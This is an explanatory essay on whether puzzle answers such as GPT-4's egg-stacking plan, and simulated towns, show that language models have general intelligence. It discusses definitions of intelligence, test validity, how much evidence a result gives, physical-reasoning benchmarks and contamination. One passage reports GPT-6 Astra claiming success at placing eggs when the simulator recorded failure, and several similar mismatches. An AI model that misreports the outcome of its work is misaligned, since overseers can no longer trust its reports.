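# Are puzzle-solving and simulated societies evidence that language models have general intelligence?

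## What would count as evidence of general intelligence?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. Since about 2023, people have argued over whether the most capable of them have general intelligence, which here means the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Much of the argument stems from two kinds of demonstration. In one, a model gives a sensible answer to an unfamiliar-looking puzzle, as when OpenAI's GPT-4 explained how to stack nine eggs, a book, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. In the other, researchers place many model-driven characters in a shared virtual setting and lifelike group behaviour follows, as in Smallville, a simulated town whose residents passed on invitations to a party. Some observers have concluded that the models already have general intelligence, at least in an early form.

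Whether that follows depends on what one means by general intelligence, and on how else a model could have produced the same result.

### Models, prompts, agents and harnesses

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a language model as any model for producing natural language. Current language models are neural networks trained on a huge quantity of text to predict the next word in a sequence. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and the biggest models have billions or possibly trillions of them. Most of the training text comes from the internet, and Kearns points out that it is full of the products of human thinking, such as political arguments, mathematical working and recalled historical facts. A model that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at imitating those products.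 Both sides of the dispute can use this point, because being able to reason surely helps a model predict the next line of a proof, but so does having seen a great many proofs.

A prompt is the text given to a model, including the question and any instructions or examples. A model on its own takes in the prompt, returns more text, and keeps no memory of the exchange.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as anything that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts what it does next. To turn a language model into an agent, engineers wrap it in code called a harness. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, runs outside tools such as a web browser, stores what has happened so far, and repeats the cycle without a person steering each step. The characters in Smallville are agents in this sense.

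An agent's success can depend heavily on its harness, the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the same model scored at most 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such external storage to a notebook, which some philosophers count as part of a person's thinking if the person relies on it. The comparison seems fair for memory that would serve any task, but it would be a poor one for a harness that contained the rules of a particular game, because the programmer would then have done some of the solving.

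### Three definitions

The oldest definition comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds mental tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes how Charles Spearman noticed in the early twentieth century that people who did well on one kind of intelligence test tended to do well on other, seemingly unrelated kinds. He proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, explained the correlations. Later theories put *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities below it and skills at particular tasks at the bottom. Psychologists trust the tests partly because the scores predict other things, especially academic performance.

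On this view, evidence of general intelligence in a machine would be good results on a broad battery of tests, provided that systems that do well on some of the tests also tend to do well on the rest. A single good answer is very weak evidence, because a common factor is a pattern across many tests and many test-takers. The test-takers must also not have practised for the test, which psychologists can usually assume of people but not of machines. In the 1960s, for example, a programmer named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in human intelligence tests. Chollet says that with programs like this, the developer solves the abstract problem and the program merely stores the solution.

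Computer scientists wanted a definition that did not depend on human test-takers. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced dozens of informal definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed this mathematically. An agent is anything, even a person pushing buttons, that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards from an environment. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

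The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

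The formula gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a high reward in chess, but chess is one term in an infinite sum and has a small weight. In nearly every other environment, Deep Blue would achieve next to nothing. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward in the past would score higher overall. On this definition, evidence of general intelligence is reward across many different environments, including very simple ones.

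Nobody can compute Υ, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Hutter say that they are offering a definition and that a practical test could only try a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and conceded that doing so is not straightforward. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the weights determine which successes matter most, and someone who cares about hospitals and law courts has no obvious reason to favour environments with short descriptions.

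Testing on a finite sample brings back the problem of practice, because an agent can get far on prepared answers across fifty environments, though not across infinitely many. Chollet's definition of intelligence starts from this problem. He argues that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a program that stores a vast number of recorded situations, each with the right response, and handles every new situation by looking up the nearest recorded one. With enough data, it could master any video game while having almost no ability to deal with anything new. We rightly infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because no one is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in another way.

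Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure must account for what was built into the system, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from those it had met before. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Evidence of general intelligence would be a record of learning, with the starting point and the amount of practice known. A good answer on its own is weak evidence, which makes language models hard to assess because their training text is enormous and mostly unpublished. Chollet's practical response was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar.

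He does not claim to have found the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles.

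The same machine can rate high under one of these definitions and low under another. A system that knows an enormous amount but learns new things slowly could do well on many psychometric tests, some of which reward acquired abilities such as reading, and could collect plenty of reward in familiar environments. Chollet would rate it low because it learns slowly. Language models look at least somewhat like this system, so part of the disagreement about them is over what "intelligence" means. But success at one task, or one family of tasks, is not enough under any of the definitions.

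### Why a test can mislead

Even with an agreed definition of general intelligence, what a system does on a test can differ from what it is able to do. Cognitive scientists call the first performance and the second competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both without assuming a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic.

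Language models can do the equivalent of both. As an example of misleading success, van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a simple code. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% right when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so much of the success must have come from filling in plausible words. Newer models that write out their reasoning do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

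A model can fail a test despite having the ability that the researchers care about. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an example from Hu and Frank's work on grammar. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which one the model treats as more probable. The second method often gives better results. Answering questions about grammar is a separate task from tracking grammar, and a model may do badly at the first even if it can do the second. Unequal test conditions can also make failure misleading. In a comparison of people and models on deeply nested sentences, the people received instructions, training and feedback, and the models received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

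It is sometimes hard to tell whether a result overstates or understates a model's ability. Webb and colleagues found that models could solve analogies between strings of letters about as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. Both explanations fit the drop in scores. Choosing between them would require testing the counting separately or giving the model a tool that counts.

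A method also isn't necessarily a shortcut just because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned an algorithm for addition that no person uses. If it works on any pair of numbers, the model can add. The algorithm differs from a giant table of memorised sums in how widely it works, since the table fails on any sum it doesn't contain.

Researchers discuss the quality of a test in terms of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test items) provides evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The paper breaks every benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer word problems from primary-school mathematics, and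 the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The connection between any two of these parts can be weak. For example, if the items come from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a high score will not predict how a model handles harder ones.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Among articles that defined the phenomenon they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The two famous demonstrations do no better under the same analysis. In the egg puzzle, the phenomenon is something like physical reasoning, the task is a single request, and the metric is a reader's feeling that the answer makes sense. In a simulated town,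 it is unclear what phenomenon is being measured.

### How much a result should count

Millière and Rathkopf conclude that successes and failures are both defeasible evidence, meaning that further facts can overturn what they seem to show. A likelihood ratio gives a more exact measure of how strong such evidence is. It is the probability of the result if the model has the ability, divided by the probability of the same result if a rival explanation that doesn't require the ability is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't help in choosing between the two. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before the result) by the ratio gives the updated odds.

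The numbers in this example are invented. Before a test, someone thinks there is a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, that a model can reason about physical objects. The only rival explanation for a good answer is that the model borrows from similar puzzles in its training text. A model with the ability would answer a stacking puzzle well with probability 0.9, and a model that only borrows would do so with probability 0.6. One good answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, to 0.375, which raises the probability of the ability from 20% to about 27%. The increase is small, even if the answer is very impressive, because the rival explanation also made a good answer fairly likely.

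Suppose instead that the researchers write 20 new variations of the puzzle and the model solves at least 18. At the same two rates, and if the variations are independent, a model with the ability would do this about 68% of the time, and a model that only borrows would do it about 0.36% of the time. The result is therefore roughly 187 times as likely if the model has the ability. Starting again from 20%, the probability that it has the ability rises to about 98%.

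Even a score of exactly 15 out of 20 would lower the probability of the ability from 20% to about 10%, because that score is more than twice as probable at a success rate of 0.6 as at 0.9. A single bad answer would lower it from 20% to about 6%, assuming nothing else interfered with performance. If a confusing answer format had reduced the success rates from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.2, a bad answer would lower the probability only from 20% to about 18%. An unrelated obstacle makes failure weak evidence, much as a shortcut does for success.

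People who disagree about a demonstration often disagree about the 0.6, the estimate of how well a model could do without the ability. Settling that number requires looking for the puzzle in the training text, or changing its details and seeing whether the model still solves it. Researchers also need to check whether the results are independent. If one trick from the training text solves all 20 variations, they succeed or fail together, and the whole batch provides about as much evidence as one answer. Even basic statistical care is rare in this field. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

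The 98% in the example is also only the probability of physical reasoning. If the claim is about general intelligence, a narrow talent for stacking puzzles becomes a rival explanation, and it makes 18 successes out of 20 about as likely as general intelligence does. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore close to 1, and a thousand more stacking puzzles wouldn't change that. Only other kinds of tasks, on which a narrow talent would fail, could distinguish them.

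## What does the egg-stacking answer show about physical reasoning?

The egg puzzle comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper by fourteen Microsoft researchers, published in March 2023. The lead author was the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck. Microsoft had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI, and Bubeck's group got access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, months before the public did. After experimenting with it for a long time, they concluded that the model showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence.

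In *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 radio episode of This American Life, Bubeck and his colleagues recall that they mostly invented their own tests, because GPT-4 might already have seen any question available online. Bubeck admits that the stacking question sounds a little weird, and says he wanted something that was not on the internet.

### The stack and the unicorn

The prompt was a request for a stable way to stack the book, nine eggs, laptop, bottle and nail. Bubeck also gave it to ChatGPT, which ran on an older model at the time. ChatGPT's answer was to stand the bottle on a flat surface, balance the nail on the bottle, and place the eggs on the nail.

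GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat on a table or floor as a sturdy base, then arranging the nine eggs on it in a three-by-three square, with some space between them, to spread the weight evenly. The laptop would go on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap with its point facing up. The New York Times report, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, adds that GPT-4 warned against cracking the eggs and said to place the laptop with its screen facing down and its keyboard facing up. Those two directions are consistent if the laptop is closed, because the screen then faces down onto the keys.

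Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer", and it is a sensible one. The eggs are the awkward objects to stack, and the best use for them is probably a single layer under something flat and rigid. If a nail can stand at all, it will stand on its head.

Bubeck's group judged the answer by reading it, and some of it looks doubtful. GPT-4 claimed that the laptop would fit snugly within the boundaries of the book and the eggs, but most laptops are larger than most books. Eggs also differ slightly in height, so a rigid laptop resting on nine of them would usually touch only three, and the weight would not spread evenly. The stack could still stand if the combined centre of mass of the laptop, bottle and nail lay above the triangle formed by those three eggs. Because of the gaps between the eggs, nothing holds them in place, and a slight slope or a nudge could set the whole layer rolling.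 The stack may well work on a level table with a careful builder. Reading the answer can't settle whether it would, and a reader who finds it convincing is relying on the same rough intuitions that the test was meant to find in GPT-4.

The researchers ran a better check on the unicorn drawing. Bubeck wondered whether a model that had learned only from text could draw, so he asked GPT-4 for a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams that few people would use to draw animals. Its code drew an oval body, four rectangular legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, and a yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the code for some existing pink unicorn, so the researchers deleted the lines that drew the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. They then gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4 and asked it to add a horn,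 which it placed on the head.

A memorised drawing would not have been enough, because the head was no longer where the original code had put it. GPT-4 had to work out from the code which shape was the head and where its top lay. If the code still had labels for the body parts, this would have been easier, but GPT-4 would still have needed the right coordinates. This small variation test is more informative than the egg answer because the researchers changed something and could see on the screen whether the result was correct. However, it tests the layout of shapes on a flat page, where nothing has weight or can fall over.

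### One answer chosen from many

The two answers are strikingly different, and the comparison with ChatGPT shows that the puzzle was not so easy that any model would get it right. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. One answer from each model therefore can't show how often either would succeed.

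The choice of examples is a larger problem. Suppose a model answers 30% of unusual prompts well. If researchers try ten, and the results are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A paper that prints only a success will look as impressive as one about a model that nearly always succeeds.

How the researchers chose the example greatly affects how far it should move anyone's opinion. Suppose someone again starts at 20% that the model can reason about physical objects, and that a model with the ability answers well 90% of the time and a model without it 30% of the time (the numbers are still invented). If the researchers had picked one prompt in advance and reported the result, a good answer would be three times as likely from a model with the ability, and the probability would rise from 20% to about 43%. If they tried ten prompts and reported the best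 answer, they were almost certain to get a good one whether or not the model had the ability, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.03 and the probability stays just above 20%.

Surprising results can be selected without anyone being dishonest. The Microsoft researchers met every Friday to share their latest experiences with GPT-4, and people naturally bring their most surprising results to such a meeting. They also knew about many failures. According to This American Life, GPT-4 was terrible at noughts and crosses, made basic mistakes in arithmetic, and confidently placed an airport McDonald's in the wrong part of the terminal. The researchers had better evidence than their readers because they had watched the model succeed and fail for months. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the group, at first believed that GPT-4 understood nothing, but gave up that view after trying for many days to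 defend it. Readers of the egg example have only one printed answer, and they don't know how many other prompts the group tried.

Deccan Herald reports that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims because Bubeck's group had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. A failure to reproduce an example with the public version would therefore prove little, because the change of model could explain it. A success would not establish what the early version could do either.

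*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* described its approach as subjective and informal and conceded that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited that concession when he accused big companies of turning the research paper into a form of publicity. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was a little kinder in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), saying that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" before it makes over-the-top claims. Ringer's view seems about right for the egg puzzle, because the answer was a good reason to start measuring physical reasoning properly.

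### Knowing about objects

GPT-4's answer is direct evidence only of the ability to describe an arrangement that sounds right. Physical reasoning can also mean predicting what particular objects will do, or acting on objects and getting the intended result. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone may know that flat things belong under round things but misjudge whether a particular laptop will tip, or may judge that correctly and then knock the eggs onto the floor.

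*NEWTON* (2023) tested that ability in several models with a set of multiple-choice questions about the physical attributes of objects. GPT-4 averaged between 71.5% and 76.6%, depending on the prompt, and an older OpenAI model averaged between 57.9% and 64.2%. The improvement that Bubeck noticed between ChatGPT and GPT-4 was therefore probably real, though smaller than his two answers suggest. The prompt could matter as much as the model. On one attribute, GPT-4 scored 65.5% with one prompt and 88.5% with another.

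Stacking nine eggs also requires using familiar things in unfamiliar ways. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) tested this with 20 problems in which a person lacks the usual tool and has to pick a substitute. In one, the person has to hammer a nail without a hammer, and the options include a saucepan and a screwdriver. The saucepan is the better choice because it is heavy and has a flat, hard bottom, but the screwdriver is tempting because it is a tool and is often stored and mentioned with hammers. GPT-3.5 answered this problem correctly 30% of the time, and GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, did so 80% of the time. Across all 20 problems, GPT-4o scored 11 percentage points below the human participants and 36 points above GPT-3.5.

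So by early 2025 models had a good deal of usable knowledge about everyday objects, and GPT-4's egg answer was not just luck. We would expect a system to learn such things from text. People often write about what is heavy, fragile or flat, but rarely about exactly how far a particular laptop can stick out over a particular book. About 65% of the people in the substitution study said they solved the problems by visualising them, which suggests they were doing something closer to prediction.

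### Predicting what will happen

Stacking is a very clean test of prediction because a stack stands only if, at every level, the combined centre of mass of everything above lies over the area of contact. A physics simulator, which calculates how objects move under gravity, contact and friction, can check this for thousands of stacks. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) used 888 simulated stacks of two to six objects and asked vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, whether each one was stable. None of the models with openly available weights was right more than 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time if stable and unstable stacks are equally common. Accuracy rose slightly with the size of a model's language component, so more of the same training may help, but the effect was weak.

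Part of *WorldBench* (2026) describes physical situations entirely in words, including some about motion and about what supports what, so poor vision can't explain the models' results there. In one example, a ball rolls down a ramp towards a solid block. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.7%, only slightly better than chance. These models were all from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

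Later models still do poorly on physics problems that combine several skills. *TriPhysBench* (2026) tested six models on problems that involve perceiving a scene, recalling physical knowledge and reasoning with both. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a mean score of 0.50 out of 1 for correct answers. Its accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher on questions that depended on physical knowledge than on questions that depended on measurements, and five of the six models showed a gap in the same direction. In the egg-stacking problem, recalling that laptops are flat is roughly like the first kind of question, and judging whether a particular laptop fits on the book is roughly like the second.

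*PhysMent* (2026) let seven models run experiments in 105 simulated scenes from classical mechanics before answering questions about them. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 67%. The models did reasonably well on qualitative questions involving a single concept, with scores of up to 80%, but most fell below 30% on the hardest single-concept problems, which required precise measurements over several steps. The researchers traced the failures to poor experimentation. Although the models seemed to understand the physical concepts well enough, they answered too early, explored inefficiently, or failed to use what the simulator had shown them.

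Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem with *ESI-Bench*, which uses simulated rooms full of household objects. Its 3,081 tasks include predicting whether things are stable and finding out what fits inside what. The model moves a virtual body through the room, looks at objects or handles them, and must answer within 30 steps. The researchers also showed models the views along an ideal route through the room, to test whether failures came from misreading images or from choosing the wrong actions. With these views, the models largely succeeded at most types of task, so the main difficulty was deciding where to look and what to touch. Thirty randomly chosen views often made performance worse.

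Hong and colleagues also watched people do the tasks. People looked for a viewpoint that might prove them wrong and changed their minds when it did. The models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, settled on an answer early and were highly confident whether the evidence was good or bad. GPT-4's confident claim that the laptop would fit snugly may be an early example of the same pattern, although a model that can only write text cannot check by looking.

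### Building and acting

The most direct way to test a stacking plan is to carry it out. *I-PHYRE* (2023), an early attempt at this kind of test, required GPT-4 to remove blocks from a simulated scene at the right moments to produce a particular result. GPT-4 succeeded at simple tasks that involved support but failed at others, even when given detailed rules and a description of every object.

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models in six simulated environments. To make the tasks easier, it labelled the important objects in most environments and let the models choose from short lists of actions instead of specifying exact forces and positions. In a puzzle called PHYRE, for example, a model has to place one ball so that it sets off the right chain of collisions, choosing from only 25 positions and five sizes. Even the most advanced models generally solved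 fewer than 4% of these puzzles at the first attempt. When they could see what had gone wrong and try again, the best success rate within ten attempts was still only 23.1%. The models did much better at removing blocks, where OpenAI's o3 reached 81.7% within ten attempts.

For three games, Xu and colleagues also measured how well a human player did and what a program would achieve by choosing actions at random.

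| Game | Random actions | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 48.0% | 100% (GPT-4o-mini) | 100% |
| Angry Birds | 17.6% | 41.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 26.1% (Claude 4.0 Opus) | 41.4% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, got a perfect score at pool by hitting the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket, which happened to work. The game always started the same way and the model always gave the same response, so a hundred games provided about as much evidence as one. Anyone who saw only the score, or only a video of one game, would have credited the model with a skill it did not have.

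Xu and colleagues also asked the models to predict the result of each action before taking it. Making predictions helped a little on simple tasks and often hurt performance on harder ones. In one task, Claude 4.0 Sonnet had to move a robotic arm to a green object. It correctly described how the base should rotate and the segments extend towards the target, but its commands did not produce that movement, and it gave identical commands on the first and fifth attempts. The model would have passed if the researchers had marked only its descriptions, as Bubeck's group did with the eggs.

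The bridge task in *BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a full-scale egg test. A model plans a bridge in words, drafts and revises the design, then issues building commands one at a time. A geometry program carries out each command or returns the reason it is impossible, for instance that two parts would collide. The finished bridge goes into Besiege, a construction game with realistic physics, where it has to carry a steadily increasing load across a gap. Every model attempted every task 64 times.

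GPT-5 built a successful bridge in 85.9% of attempts at the narrowest gap, 59.4% at the middle one and 10.9% at the widest. Of the other eight models in the main comparison, only one bridged the widest gap, in 3.1% of its attempts. Sixty-four attempts are enough for a usable estimate, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on the middle figure. Because of the selection effect, someone who ran GPT-5 ten times on the widest gap and kept the best result would have a working bridge to show about two times in three, even though the model fails nearly nine times in ten.

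GPT-5's success at the easier levels is still real evidence of physical competence. A design has to stand up in the simulator, however plausible it sounds, and luck can't easily explain success in most of 64 attempts. The sharp drop at wider gaps is harder to interpret because wider bridges need more parts (GPT-5 used about 40 for the narrowest gap and 116 for the widest). A model might fail because it misjudges the forces or because it makes one mistake in a long series of commands.

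In February 2026, *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) summarised the field by saying that good reasoning in language did not turn into robust physical prediction and control. That summary now needs qualifying. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on 12 robotics benchmarks, most of them simulations in which the model controlled robot arms, hands or whole humanoid bodies. Its success rate exceeded 95% on one family of tabletop tasks and on a set of humanoid tasks, and reached 87.3% on a benchmark for dexterous hands.

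These figures come from generous conditions. Where a benchmark supplied recordings of successful attempts, GPT-6 Astra first studied them and wrote itself notes, example movements and small programs to use during the test. The researchers argue that this is fair because specialised robot systems train on the same recordings, but the scores still partly reflect preparation for known tasks. The researchers tested four of the humanoid tasks both ways, and the model succeeded 70.8% of the time without the recordings and 90.8% with them. The lower figure is arguably more impressive, because the model had no demonstrations to copy.

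The model also got up to ten times the usual number of steps on most benchmarks. On a difficult set of two-armed tasks called RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because it could notice a failed grasp and try something else. Correcting mistakes is part of physical skill, and people do it all the time, but it works only when the mistake can be undone. When a cup tipped over and its contents spilled, GPT-6 Astra stood the cup up again and carried on pouring, and the attempt still failed. Extra steps would likewise be of limited use with nine real eggs, because a broken egg can't be repaired.

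In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to take four eggs from a basket and put them in a holder. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra moved all four and reported that they were still seated after it withdrew its hands, but the simulator recorded a failure and gave only partial credit. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the model's report of success did not match the actual state of the objects. GPT-4's claim that its stack would be stable was also a model's report of success, but no simulator checked it.

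Results on real robots were more mixed. The researchers connected GPT-6 Astra to eight robots without demonstrations, though people wrote instructions about each robot's cameras, limits and controls and sometimes gave hints about where to grip. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one robot, completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on another, and failed to insert a plug in all 11 trials across three robots. Borrowing phrases from text can't explain the success with rigid objects, so the evidence that this model has some general competence with them is far stronger than the egg answer was for GPT-4. Inserting a plug requires controlling contact to within a very small distance, which is hard for a model that thinks for many seconds between movements.

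Recordings also helped less as tasks became less like the recorded ones. GPT-6 Astra had its lowest success rate on a group of RoboDojo tasks that had no demonstrations, where it relied on notes from the other groups. The researchers then built a trial benchmark set in ordinary households, with no demonstrations and a world that kept moving while the model was thinking. There the model struggled to figure out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms worked. This is a serious limitation for any claim about general intelligence, because Bubeck's group chose the egg puzzle for its unfamiliarity.

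## Was the puzzle solved or remembered?

A puzzle can be new to its author even though the model's training text contains the answer in another form. Bubeck was probably the first person to ask how to stack nine eggs with a laptop and a nail. The solution may have been less new than the question, because many people have written that flat, rigid objects make good bases and that pointed objects go on top.

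Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains a test item, its answer or something closely related. For a puzzle, that could be an exact copy, a paraphrase, or a different puzzle with the same kind of solution, which the model can use as a template.

### Why a search for copies misses so much

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports indexing sequences of eight word-pieces from its benchmarks and removing training documents that matched too closely. Even in the worst dataset, the matches came to only 0.026% of documents. This kind of search can't find a puzzle that someone has reworded. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) warns that translated test items can also slip through and still raise scores, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) gives the same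 warning about fragments of solutions and records of people discussing a problem.

To find out how much slips through, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that would teach a model enough to solve a test item even though the wording differs. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does the same job by a different method. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The researchers then tested the duplicates against filters that several developers have described. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates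 for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

A duplicate doesn't necessarily help, since a model may retain very little of a text that appears once in a vast training set. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore gave three small models extra training on a mixture that included disguised versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Each problem had four disguised versions per 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate the researchers had estimated for real training data. On the other half of the problems, which had no duplicates in the mixture, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the disguised versions.

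So these models had done more than memorise answers, but had not clearly gained a general skill. In a related experiment with heavier doses, Olmo 3's accuracy on MuSR rose by about 20 points while its accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The flat result is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on those puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on new items of the same kind but not on related tasks. Some gains did go further, as when training on disguised Python exercises raised accuracy on a separate programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

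Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't do this kind of search. They need tests that a model can't pass from memory alone.

### Puzzles written after the training cutoff

The simplest control is to use puzzles newer than the training cutoff, the date after which a model's developers added no more text. The training data can't contain these puzzles, though it can contain older ones that closely resemble them.

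*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind, contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists write riddles, ciphers and logic problems for one another. The person who posts a puzzle normally knows the answer and marks the first correct reply, so the answers are fairly trustworthy. The collection includes 254 puzzles posted on or after 1 May 2026, later than the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models in the study. The other three have cutoffs in June 2026.

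All nine models attempted the same 255 puzzles, which included 56 of the new ones. The models had no tools, so they couldn't look up answers. When an answer did not match the accepted one exactly, another language model compared the two. This judge decided about half of the successes, but replacing it with either of two other judges changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points.

| Model | Stated cutoff | All 255 puzzles | Posted 2020 or earlier | Posted from May 2026 |
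|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 74.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | April 2026 or earlier | 62.9% | 63.6% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K3 | April 2026 or earlier | 60.7% | 63.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 60.0% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 51.1% | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | April 2026 or earlier | 49.8% | 54.9% | 36.5% |
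| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 33.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 or earlier | 28.3% | 29.6% | 19.6% |

Every model did worse on the newest puzzles than on the oldest, as we would expect if the models remembered some of the old answers. But with only 56 new puzzles, each drop has a standard error of about 8 points, and only the drops for Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 are more than twice that. Two of these models, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, might have seen the new puzzles. On average, the three models with June cutoffs dropped by about 15 points and the other six by about 11. If memory were the main cause, the models with June cutoffs should have dropped less than the others.

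The new puzzles may be harder. But scores did not fall steadily with date. Six of the nine models did better on the 36 puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on the older ones. In a larger run, Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% of those from 2021 to 2024, although both periods came before its cutoff. This drop could reflect memory, since older puzzles have had more time to spread across the internet, or it could reflect difficulty. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate the two.

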